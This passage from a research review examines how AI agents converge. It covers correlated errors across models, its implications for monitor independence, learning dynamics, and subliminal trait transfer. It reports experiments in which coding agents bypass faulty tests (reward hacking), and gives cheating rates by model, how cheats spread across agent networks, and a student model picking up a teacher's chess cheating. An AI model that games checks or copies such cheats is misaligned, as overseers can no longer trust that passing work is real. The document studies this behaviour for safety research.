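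Jiang and colleagues' pairs still exceeded a similarity of 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also found much repetition in the ideas themselves. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, 80.5% included a river. However, people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

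*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people on standard creativity tests. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after adjusting for differences in how the answers were structured. This comparison is better evidence that the models are unusually similar than a high similarity score alone.

Even a task with several defensible answers produced little variety. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models from ten families, each working alone, to interpret 15 fictional psychotherapy cases. They calculated an effective number of interpretations, which counts near-duplicates as roughly one and two texts with a similarity of 0.8 as about 1.4. The 16 models together averaged 1.69 effective interpretations, compared with 1.43 for repeated runs of one model. Some of this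 similarity probably arose because every model wrote as a clinical supervisor and followed the same outline.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Overall agreement is a poor measure of independence on questions with a correct answer, since good models agree whenever they are both right. If two models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%. An older measure called error consistency therefore subtracts this expected 82%:

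(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the models are in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probabilities that models assign to each option. They found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model judging others gives higher scores to those similar to it, even after controlling for accuracy.

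Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made somewhat more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

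Correlated errors greatly reduce the value of adding more models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If n is the number of models and r the average correlation, the effective number of independent votes is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

which gives about 2.2 for the nine models. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

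Using several developers' models therefore restores some independence, but not much. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same family and 0.39 for models from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing models when they made rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers, and 30 from different models to about 1.65.

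*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These models didn't communicate, so interaction can't explain their similarity. Training may not explain it either, because a tempting wrong option can mislead even models that have little in common.

People face difficult questions too, and Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. That suggests difficulty isn't the whole explanation. However, the comparison favours people. Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most human annotators chose, so the people, unlike the models, could not nearly all be wrong on the same question.

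Anderson recommends that monitors come from a different model family than the agents they check. This seems a reasonable starting point, but model family is an unreliable guide to which models make similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a large Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing the large Qwen judge helped most when the replacement's errors were least similar to the original judge's, and that combination used only Qwen models. The experiment covered just six setups, but it suggests that designers should measure shared errors on the intended task rather than rely on model family.

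### Separating shared origin from influence

Shalizi and Thomas note that researchers usually can't make one person do something to see whether another does the same, let alone repeat the trial. Researchers can do both with AI agents, because they control what each agent reads and can restart it from the same state.

The basic control is to run isolated copies with the same instructions, as Fadel and colleagues did. The copies also need a similar amount of time to think, since an agent may change its mind just by writing more. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) compares agents that interact for 30 rounds with agents that have the same instructions but no rounds, and with solo agents that reason, reconsider and update their memory in every round without receiving messages. Comparing the solo agents with those that had no rounds measures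 the effect of generating more text, while comparing them with the interacting agents comes closer to measuring influence. Another group, with neither instructions nor interaction, shows how much copies vary by chance.

Such a comparison can show that influence is real but small. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) gave some agents only a topic and showed others a feed of their peers' most-liked posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the feed increased the similarity of the agents' wording by 0.008 across four model families and by 0.011 across three models of different sizes. Both increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Without the topic-only runs, though, readers could easily have attributed all of the agents' similarity to the feed.

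An agent can also have a lasting influence on others. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that one biased agent in a hiring system made other agents biased, and that they stayed biased after it was removed. Shared origin alone wouldn't explain why adding that agent changed the others.

Changing a neighbour's output, as Yang did to measure coupling, tests for influence more directly. The neighbour's messages should come from a script, because a live neighbour's answers depend on its own accuracy, random variation and what it has read. *LLMs Trust Their Own* used scripted peers for this reason and compared the results with the model's answers under no social pressure. However, scripted peers can't respond to the agent, so the test leaves out any feedback between them.

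Researchers can also compare agents that talked to each other with agents from separate groups that had the same setup. If agents in the same group agree 85% of the time and agents from different groups agree 80% of the time, the extra 5 percentage points suggest influence. But this control fails if interaction pushes every group to the same answer. For example, collective bias in the naming game could lead every group to settle on M even if its members started with no preference. Agents from different groups would then match as often as agents from the same group, so the comparison would show no influence. Comparing the groups with isolated copies of the agents would reveal the influence, because the isolated copies would match only about half the time.

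The shuffle also has to break the connection that the experiment is testing. *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain* (2026) reassigned agents' records of their peers to different peers, to test whether it mattered whom a record described. But each agent kept its record of itself, and some records of peers with useful evidence went to other peers who also had useful evidence, so about a third of the records learned from agents with evidence still pointed to an agent with evidence. An incomplete shuffle like this can make a real effect look smaller than it is.

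Agents that start out alike have little room to become more alike, so an experiment that uses only copies of one model can make influence look weaker than it would be among different models. Suppose that copies agree 80% of the time in isolation and 85% after contact, while agents from two different models agree 60% and then 80% of the time. Contact adds 5 points for the copies and 20 for the mixed pairs, even though the copies agree more often in both conditions. Mixing models therefore helps most when isolated tests have already shown that they answer differently.

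## Does convergence hold when agents keep learning from one another?

Training can change how an agent responds to its neighbours, so agents that now move toward their neighbours' average may stop doing so after the next update. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices while their model weights stayed fixed, so their behaviour is weak evidence about agents whose weights change as they interact. Agents that keep learning can settle into stable but different behaviours, and they can also become alike for reasons other than copying one another.

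### Flocks that learn from rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If researchers reward simulated birds for matching their neighbours' velocities, we would expect the birds to flock, so several groups have rewarded something else.

Brambati (2025), in *Flocking in unbounded space*, a doctoral thesis, rewarded birds for staying at a moderate distance from their neighbours. The birds fly at constant speed over an endless plane. At each step, a bird turns towards a blend of its neighbours' average heading and the direction of their centre. It learns which blend to use at each average distance d from its neighbours. The cost of being at that distance is

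L(d) = 1/d − 2/√d

which is lowest at d = 1. It rises steeply when birds crowd together and gently when they drift apart, and any step that lowers it counts as a reward.

After training, groups of 100 birds flew almost in parallel, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical headings and random headings score close to 0. They had learned to copy their neighbours' headings at distances below about 2. At greater distances, the exact blend hardly mattered, and even a random blend kept the flock together.

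Brambati then shifted the cost so that it was lowest at a distance of zero. The birds still stayed together, but they steered almost entirely towards their neighbours' centre and had no common direction. Alignment helped only when crowding was penalised, presumably because birds on parallel courses neither collide nor separate.

Alignment also depends on what the birds can sense. In *Learning to flock through reinforcement* (2019), Durve, Peruani and Celani trained agents to keep contact with their group, and alignment emerged though they had no other aim. But those agents sensed only their neighbours' velocities, not their positions, so they couldn't simply steer towards them. Brambati's result is also limited, because the birds had only two ingredients to choose from, and alignment was one of them.

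*Learning to flock in open space by avoiding collisions and staying together* (Brambati, Celani and colleagues, 2025) compared birds that pooled their experience with birds that each learned alone. With 100 birds, the two methods worked about equally well. With 1,600, the birds that pooled their experience still scored about 0.94, while those that learned alone scored about 0.84 and their flock partly broke up because some of them hadn't found a good rule in time.

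The researchers also made sure that learning would settle. Each time a bird repeats an action at a given distance, it gives the new experience less weight, roughly in proportion to 1/n^0.7 on the nth repetition. The weights sum to infinity, so the bird can still correct early mistakes, but they shrink fast enough for its estimate to stop moving. Estimates are not guaranteed to settle in this way when agents keep learning at a constant rate.

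Separate learners can also arrive at the same behaviour without any reward for similarity. Muñoz-Gil, Lopez-Incera and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent aggregation from collective foraging*, rewarded 50 agents only for finding targets. The agents couldn't see the targets, but they could see other agents and whether those had just found one. Each agent learned its own rule, yet the rules came out nearly identical because all the agents were solving the same problem. Agents with short-range vision searched as if alone. When their vision reached far enough, they wandered at random, changing direction at almost every step, until they saw a successful agent and headed straight for it, which made them cluster. If agents had to compete, because a captured target became temporarily unavailable to everyone, they needed to see further before following others was worthwhile.

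Clustering may also come from a shared destination. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised simulated prey for being caught and for using energy. In open space, the prey learned to align with or without predators, but to draw together only when predators were present. In a walled area, they learned to swirl. To find out why, the researchers tested how the trained rule would steer an invisible extra prey at each point in the space. When predators were present, the rule steered it toward the lines midway between neighbouring predators. Prey that all head for the same safe line will end up together even if none follows another, so this is partly the problem of Ian and Joey on the collapsing bridge.

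Changing the agents' objective can split a flock that would otherwise align. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) started from a Vicsek-style flock of 125 agents, which normally come to share a heading. When each agent instead steered to maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can affect its own future, the flock divided into two bands moving in opposite directions. Earlier agents with a similar-sounding objective, maximising the number of different futures they could see, aligned and stayed together. The comparison shows how sensitive the outcome is to the objective, although the empowerment agents calculated their actions at every step instead of learning them.

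### Three games

Small games make it easier to see when learning leads to agreement. Suppose two agents repeatedly choose between roads A and B. Agent 1 picks A with probability x and agent 2 with probability y. In replicator learning, an action becomes more likely in proportion to how much its payoff exceeds the agent's average payoff.

In a coordination game, both agents gain 1 if they choose the same road and nothing otherwise. Road A then earns agent 1 an average of y and road B earns it 1 − y, so

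dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

and agent 2 follows the same equation with x and y exchanged. If the agents start at 0.6 and 0.7, both probabilities rise to 1. If they start at 0.6 and 0.3, both fall to 0. Road A wins whenever x and y add up to more than 1.

The agents converge here, but not by averaging. If they start at 0.6 and 0.7, averaging would leave them between those values, whereas learning takes them both outside that range. Which road they choose depends on where they start, as it did for agents with a strong majority force.

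Now suppose the road is narrow and both agents gain only if they choose different ones. This is an anti-coordination game, and the last factor in the equation changes sign:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − 2y)

Two agents that start with chances of 0.51 and 0.50 of taking a given road end up at 1 and 0, so each has its own road, which is the best result for both. But if they start out exactly equal, they both drift to 0.5 and stay there, and they get in each other's way half the time. Identical copies of a model could have this problem if a developer trains one shared rule for all of them and nothing in their contexts tells them apart. If the copies learned separately, random differences in their experience would soon break the tie.

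In matching pennies, agent 1 gains when the choices match and agent 2 gains when they differ. Agent 1 learns by the coordination equation and agent 2 by the anti-coordination one. It follows that

x(1 − x)y(1 − y)

never changes, so the agents can't settle unless they start at 0.5 each. From 0.8 and 0.5, each probability swings between 0.2 and 0.8 for ever. Over a full cycle both average exactly 0.5, the equilibrium of the game, so someone who looked only at long-run averages would wrongly conclude that the agents had settled. That is also the result for continuous learning. If both agents update at the same moment in steps of a fixed size, the swings get wider.

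(Gradient learning, in which each agent moves its probability in whichever direction raises its payoff, drops the factor x(1 − x). It leads to the same action, different actions and cycles in the same three games.)

Learning must settle in the first two games because both agents always receive the same payoff. Any change that helps one helps the other, so their expected payoff can only rise until neither has anything to gain. The same argument applies to potential games, where a single quantity rises whenever any one agent improves its own payoff. It assumes fixed payoffs, small learning steps and accurate estimates of each action's payoff. It guarantees that learning stops, but the agents may stop at different actions.

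No comparable guarantee holds for games in general. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game if agents adjust smoothly and deterministically to current play without considering one another's payoffs. Real tasks can also reward agents for matching in one respect and differing in another. Brambati's birds did best with the same heading but different positions, so asking whether they converged makes little sense without specifying heading or position.

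### Training on one another's output

Language models can also learn from one another without any reward, if developers train each new version on text that other models wrote. A simple mathematical model of this can represent each language model's behaviour with one number, such as how favourable its answers are to some policy.

Suppose there are two models, at x₁ and x₂. In each round, a share f of a model's training data is fresh data of its own, which favours z₁ or z₂. The rest is model output, of which a share a comes from the other model and 1 − a from itself. If training moves a model to the average of its data, then

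x₁(t+1) = (1 − f)[(1 − a)x₁(t) + ax₂(t)] + fz₁

and likewise for the second model. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the gap d between the models:

d(t+1) = (1 − f)(1 − 2a)d(t) + f·d*

where d* is the gap between their sources of fresh data. Without fresh data, f is 0 and this is the DeGroot model. With a = 0.2, the gap then falls by 40% per round and disappears.

Even a little fresh data prevents that. Setting d(t+1) equal to d(t) gives the final gap:

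d = f·d* / [1 − (1 − f)(1 − 2a)]

With a = 0.2, f = 0.1 and d* = 1, the long-run gap is 0.1/0.46, or about 0.22. So two models that each get 10% of their data from a different source keep about a fifth of the difference between those sources, however long they train on each other's output. Fresh data acts like the anchor in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that it comes from outside and developers can replace it. But if both models draw their fresh data from the same source, d* is 0 and the gap closes even if neither trains on the other's output.

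Fresh data also limits drift. Suppose each round of training adds a random error with a standard deviation of 1 to the models' average position. Without fresh data, that average will typically be 10 away from where it started after 100 rounds, even though the models agree with each other. With f = 0.1, the typical distance never exceeds about 2.3.

In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) analyse any number of models that fit straight-line relationships and derive a linear equation of the same form. The process settles if the original data keep some weight and the generated data have similar inputs. If every round uses only generated data, the random error keeps growing. Moderate amounts of generated data can improve all the models, because each learns indirectly from data the others kept private.

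They also tried this with three copies of OPT-350m, a small language model from Meta. Two started with different sets of science questions and one with school mathematics, and training continued for 15 rounds. When half the data came from the models' pooled output, all three soon did about equally well on each task. This was partly an improvement, because models got better at the tasks they hadn't started with. The one-number model doesn't capture this, because a network that trains on mathematics and science can learn both instead of ending up halfway between them. The models could also have scored equally while giving different answers.

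Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether having several models in such a loop helps. They divided a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly pooled the models' output, shuffled it and trained them on it again. The single model predicted real text best at first but deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average, and the best number of models rose with the number of rounds. Having several models still helped when 10% of the data in each round was original text. However, the main measure was how well the models predicted real text, so we can't tell from the results how different they remained from one another.

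### Averaging the weights themselves

Developers sometimes train copies of a model on separate data and regularly average the copies' weights. A program actually applies an averaging rule in this case, so the theorems apply directly to that step.

Training between the averaging steps pulls the copies apart again. Suppose each of two copies first moves a fraction a of the way towards the other's weights, then takes a training step that moves it a fraction η of the way towards the weights that best fit its own data. The gap between the copies follows the same equation as before, with η in place of f. With a = 0.2 and η = 0.01, the copies settle about 0.025 apart if their best-fit weights are 1 apart. Smaller training steps bring the copies closer, and the gap shrinks to zero if the training steps do so while the averaging continues.

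Models with similar weights behave similarly, but averaging weights that are far apart can ruin both models. For example, one network might detect edges with its first neuron and colours with its second, while another does the reverse. The two networks can behave identically, but averaging their weights would produce two neurons that do neither job properly. Weight averaging is therefore safest for copies that started from the same weights and haven't moved far apart.

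### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A shared starting point also matters for subliminal learning, where a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output that is unrelated to the trait. In the original experiments by Alex Cloud and colleagues, a teacher told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, provided both models shared the same base model.

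Their explanation takes only a few steps. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that includes the love of owls, and the student starts at θ₀. On any input, their outputs differ by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how the outputs respond to each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by an amount proportional to

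JᵀJΔ

The component of this change along Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. So whatever the subject of the training data, the student never moves away from the teacher along that direction. If the student started from different weights, its J would be different and the argument wouldn't hold. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar single step and finds that the pull toward the teacher weakens when the student has few unrelated outputs to match.

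This is a kind of attraction between models that a reader of the data couldn't detect. Researchers disagree about how far it extends beyond copies of one model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared initial weights are necessary. On this account, a teacher model writing numbers behaves much like a random network, so only a student model with the same internal structure can pick up the same bias from the numbers.

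Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found otherwise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained student models on number sequences from teacher models that favoured a particular animal, and compared them with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. Most of the models came from Pythia, a family of small open models, and some came from another family, OLMo.

| How the student differed from the teacher | Runs in which it named the animal more readily than every control | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
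|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is well above chance, so shared initial weights aren't necessary for transfer. But transfer was far stronger within the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student got worse at ordinary text.

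Students learned more easily when they trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text. Trained this way, students picked up the teacher's preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of this transfer may not be strictly subliminal, because the teacher's probabilities can include a raised probability for the word "bear". In a related test that used only the teacher's most likely words, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer.

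Influence was also lopsided. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but picked up little from any of them. As in the DeGroot model, such a group could still converge, but it might end up closer to the preferences of its most influential members than to the group's average.

The effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small Pythia model while training all its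 weights, so LoRA isn't essential, though the results may depend on the model and the training settings.

Models can pass on skills and behaviors this way, as well as simple preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The copy's accuracy rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. In another experiment, a teacher cheated in every game of chess. A student trained only on number sequences the teacher generated tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11% before training.

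In all the experiments, the student showed the trait less strongly than the teacher, as it would under partial averaging. If each student in a chain showed the trait half as strongly as its own teacher, the third student would have only an eighth of the original strength. The trait would last much longer if later students also trained on the first teacher's output. But the experiments only ran one way, with a fixed teacher, so they don't show what happens when two models teach each other for many rounds.

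### Estimating the communication weight

Researchers can use recorded movements to estimate how learned agents influence one another at different distances. Lu, Zhong, Tang and Maggioni describe a method for this in *Nonparametric inference of interaction laws in systems of agents from trajectory data* (2018). It estimates the influence as a function of the distance between two agents, without requiring a formula for the function's shape.

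The Cucker-Smale equation suits this approach because the communication weight ψ enters it linearly. With three agents on a line and K = 1, the acceleration of agent 1 is

⅓[ψ(r₂)(v₂ − v₁) + ψ(r₃)(v₃ − v₁)]

where r₂ and r₃ are its distances from the other two. Suppose those distances are 1 and 3. At one moment the others are faster than agent 1 by 4 and 2, and it accelerates at 1.0. In another run, at the same distances, they are faster by 1 and 5, and it accelerates at 0.7. Only one pair of weights fits both observations: ψ(1) = 0.6 and ψ(3) = 0.3. With real recordings, a researcher would divide the distances into short intervals and choose the weights that best fit thousands of such equations.

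The recordings have to include disagreement, because once all velocities are equal, every difference in the equation is zero and the data contain no information about ψ. A pull towards a favoured velocity can also look like influence between agents, so the fit needs a separate term for that pull, or the researcher has to change one agent's velocity and watch how the others respond.

A researcher could then test the Cucker-Smale model directly, using its threshold for flocking. For two agents on a line, the area under the fitted curve beyond their starting distance gives the largest relative speed that their influence can remove. The researcher would start new pairs just below and just above that speed and check whether only the slower pairs flock. The main difficulty is that whether the total area is finite depends on the curve at large distances, which the recordings may not cover.

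Brambati's birds would be a useful first case because the rule they learned is available for comparison. They would probably fail the test, since each bird responds only to its immediate neighbours. Two birds a given distance apart may influence each other in open space but not when others fly between them, and no single function of distance can represent that. For agents that are still learning, the researcher would also have to repeat the fit at several stages of training, because a prediction from the fitted curve holds only while the curve stays the same.

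## Experiments in which agents copy rule-breaking or harmful views

Most experiments so far gave agents harmless things to agree on, such as letters, words or numbers. A few recent studies test whether agents also copy behaviour their instructions forbid, or adopt views their developers wouldn't want.

The largest of these studies concerns reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

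Each agent got a programming problem with a test that contained a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could pass only by breaking these rules. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test.

### From 7% to 94%

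Vaid used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in most of the experiments. When agents running this model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code that each teammate had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. Among agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

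The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the teammates' influence. Teammates worked on the same problem, so if one was tempted to cheat, the others may well have been too. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat without seeing any other agent's cheat. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and their instructions left the sentence out.

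A later experiment avoids both problems, because Vaid wrote the record and changed only the number of accepted cheats in it.

| Model | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example had a large effect, and further examples added a little more. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. When they could see an accepted cheat, they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

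The content of the example also mattered. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one that the experimenters had written. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the idea of cheating spread rather than a particular program.

### Approval and rejection

Approval made copying more likely, but 54 of 84 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in a record with neither labels nor the sentence about acceptance. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

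Vaid also had an AI reviewer read the submissions. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a method for doing it. The effect of the labels supports the permission explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the method explanation. The method probably matters a lot here, because an agent that has only seen correct programs fail now sees a cheat pass.

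Honest examples had much less influence than examples of cheating. When Vaid added to the record a note from an honest agent that had given up on the task, 78 of 84 agents still cheated, compared with 81 without the note. A warning in the team chat worked better, reducing cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the record was unlabelled. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

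Clearing the agent's context removed most of the effect on later work, because the model's weights never changed. Some agents went on to a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

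### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One agent under Vaid's control cheated in every round, and 64 honest agents always submitted correct code. On one problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

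Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for those without one. Only six agents in each network, about 3% of those free to choose, could see the first cheater's code, so most of the 11% that cheated initially must have started for some other reason. Seeing honest agents fail may have contributed. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

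On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, even though their networks also contained a cheater. These agents were a third of the experiment's total, so four of the 12 networks seem to have had this problem from the start. Each agent in the networks worked on only one problem, so the result doesn't show that agents dropped a habit of cheating. Whether a cheat spreads therefore depends heavily on the task, and two tasks are too few to show how often it would.

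### Averaging, contagion or a threshold?

The networks didn't reach consensus, although cheating was still rising when the experiment ended. The small teams came much closer to consensus, since nearly every gpt-5.6-luna agent cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. Averaging doesn't explain either result well.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated. If each agent had copied a teammate at random, which is the equivalent of averaging for a yes-or-no choice, about 17% would have cheated. If they had followed the majority, even fewer would have, about 6.5% with a majority force of 2. One warning reduced the number of cheaters to 12, and a second reduced it to 2.

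Contagion models fit these numbers better. In simple contagion, one contact can be enough to pass something on, as with a disease. In complex contagion, an agent has a threshold and needs reinforcement from several others to reach it. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) points out that links between distant parts of a network speed up simple contagion but may do little for complex contagion, because each link delivers only a single exposure.

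Suppose that cheating spreads through the networks by simple contagion, so that in each round an agent cheats with a probability of 44% if any of its six neighbours has just cheated and 2% otherwise. Suppose also that a quarter of all neighbours are always honest. If neighbours are random, an initial cheating rate of 11% rises to 19%, 27% and then 33%, close to the 30% that Vaid observed. It would level off at about 39%, well short of consensus. If agents copied a random neighbour instead, the rate would fall to about 5% over the same three rounds, because the honest agents never change.

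This is only a rough check because the 44% comes from the same experiment. Copying a random neighbour could also produce a rise to about 27% if a further 11% of agents began cheating in every round without copying anyone. The result with six teammates is better evidence against averaging because it doesn't depend on where the first cheats came from.

Simple contagion doesn't fit the results perfectly either. If each cheat in view had an independent chance of persuading an agent, the table's first two figures for gpt-5.6-terra would imply 89% with three cheats, but the actual figure was 68%. Perhaps there are some problems on which the model won't cheat, however many examples it sees.

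Other behaviours do have a threshold. Banerjee and Moghaddas asked agents to accept or decline a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. Agents became more likely than not to accept a plausible claim after three endorsements from experts, or about nine from unreliable sources. In their simulated groups, such claims reached 67% of agents on clustered networks and 43% on random ones, as complex contagion predicts. In Vaid's experiment, cheats reached more agents on random networks (34%) than on clustered ones (26%), but the experiment was too small to establish a difference.

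The contrast makes sense because an agent can't check tomorrow's temperature, so each extra endorsement of a forecast gives it more evidence, whereas it can see how a cheat works from one example.

A single model can also show both patterns, depending on the post. Baumann and Starnini tested Mistral agents that each followed three accounts. When one of those accounts had shared a post in favour of gun rights, the agents shared it too 82% of the time. Under the same condition, they shared each of three other political posts at most 23% of the time.

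### When cheats grow and when they die out

A second study ranked models differently. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to produce two small open models that cheated on coding tests. They then gave 14 other models example programs written by the cheating models and asked them to solve new problems. The table shows the results for the commercial models after ten examples from the more influential cheating model. The last column covers only tasks where the first attempt failed and the agent could try again after seeing the error.

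| Model | Cheated on first attempt | Cheated after feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, a Claude model copied most on the first attempt, whereas in Vaid's experiments Claude was the only commercial model that never copied. The studies used different Claude versions, and newer ones may copy less. The tasks also differed. Vaid's instructions stated the rule and offered a way to give up, and no honest program could pass, though one could pass Hu's task. GPT-5.5 would have looked safe if only first attempts had been tested, so neither study supports treating one company's models as immune.

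Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose each agent reads k programs that passed the test. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent cheats if exactly one of the k is a cheat, and u₀ the chance that it passes the test when none is. If a small share x of the passing programs are cheats, an agent has about a kx chance of seeing one. It therefore produces a cheat with a probability of about kxθ₁, while passing programs appear at a rate of about u₀. The share of cheats is multiplied at each step by

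R = kθ₁ / u₀

so it grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. With k = 5 and θ₁ = 0.1, agents that solve 90% of problems have an R of 0.56, and cheats die out. If they solve only 30%, R is 1.67, and a 2% share of cheats grows to about 15% in four steps.

Cheats spread more easily on hard problems because the test removes failed honest work from view, leaving fewer honest examples to copy. This happens even when agents have no preference for copying cheats. An agent that imitates one of its k examples at random has θ₁ = 1/k, which gives R = 1/u₀, so cheats spread whenever honest agents sometimes fail.

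To test this, the researchers built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. Only the first agent had come from training that produced cheating. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the cheats. On hard problems, cheating persisted in several chains. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one kind of cheat became more common along the chain, and the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive, so later agents were doing more than repeating what they had read.

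A group's work can also become more dishonest without any agent changing its behaviour. Hu and colleagues had an orchestrator (an agent that assigns tasks) choose among four coders based on their past results. Several orchestrators chose the cheating coder more often than they chose an honest version of the same model, because the cheater's programs passed more tests. Someone who saw only the group's output might mistake this selection for imitation.

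### Harmful views and self-spreading messages

Harmful views have spread less easily than cheats in the experiments so far. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on. They gave one such idea to one agent in a team of six, let the team work on a coding project, and counted another agent as converted if its memory file clearly contained an argument for the idea.

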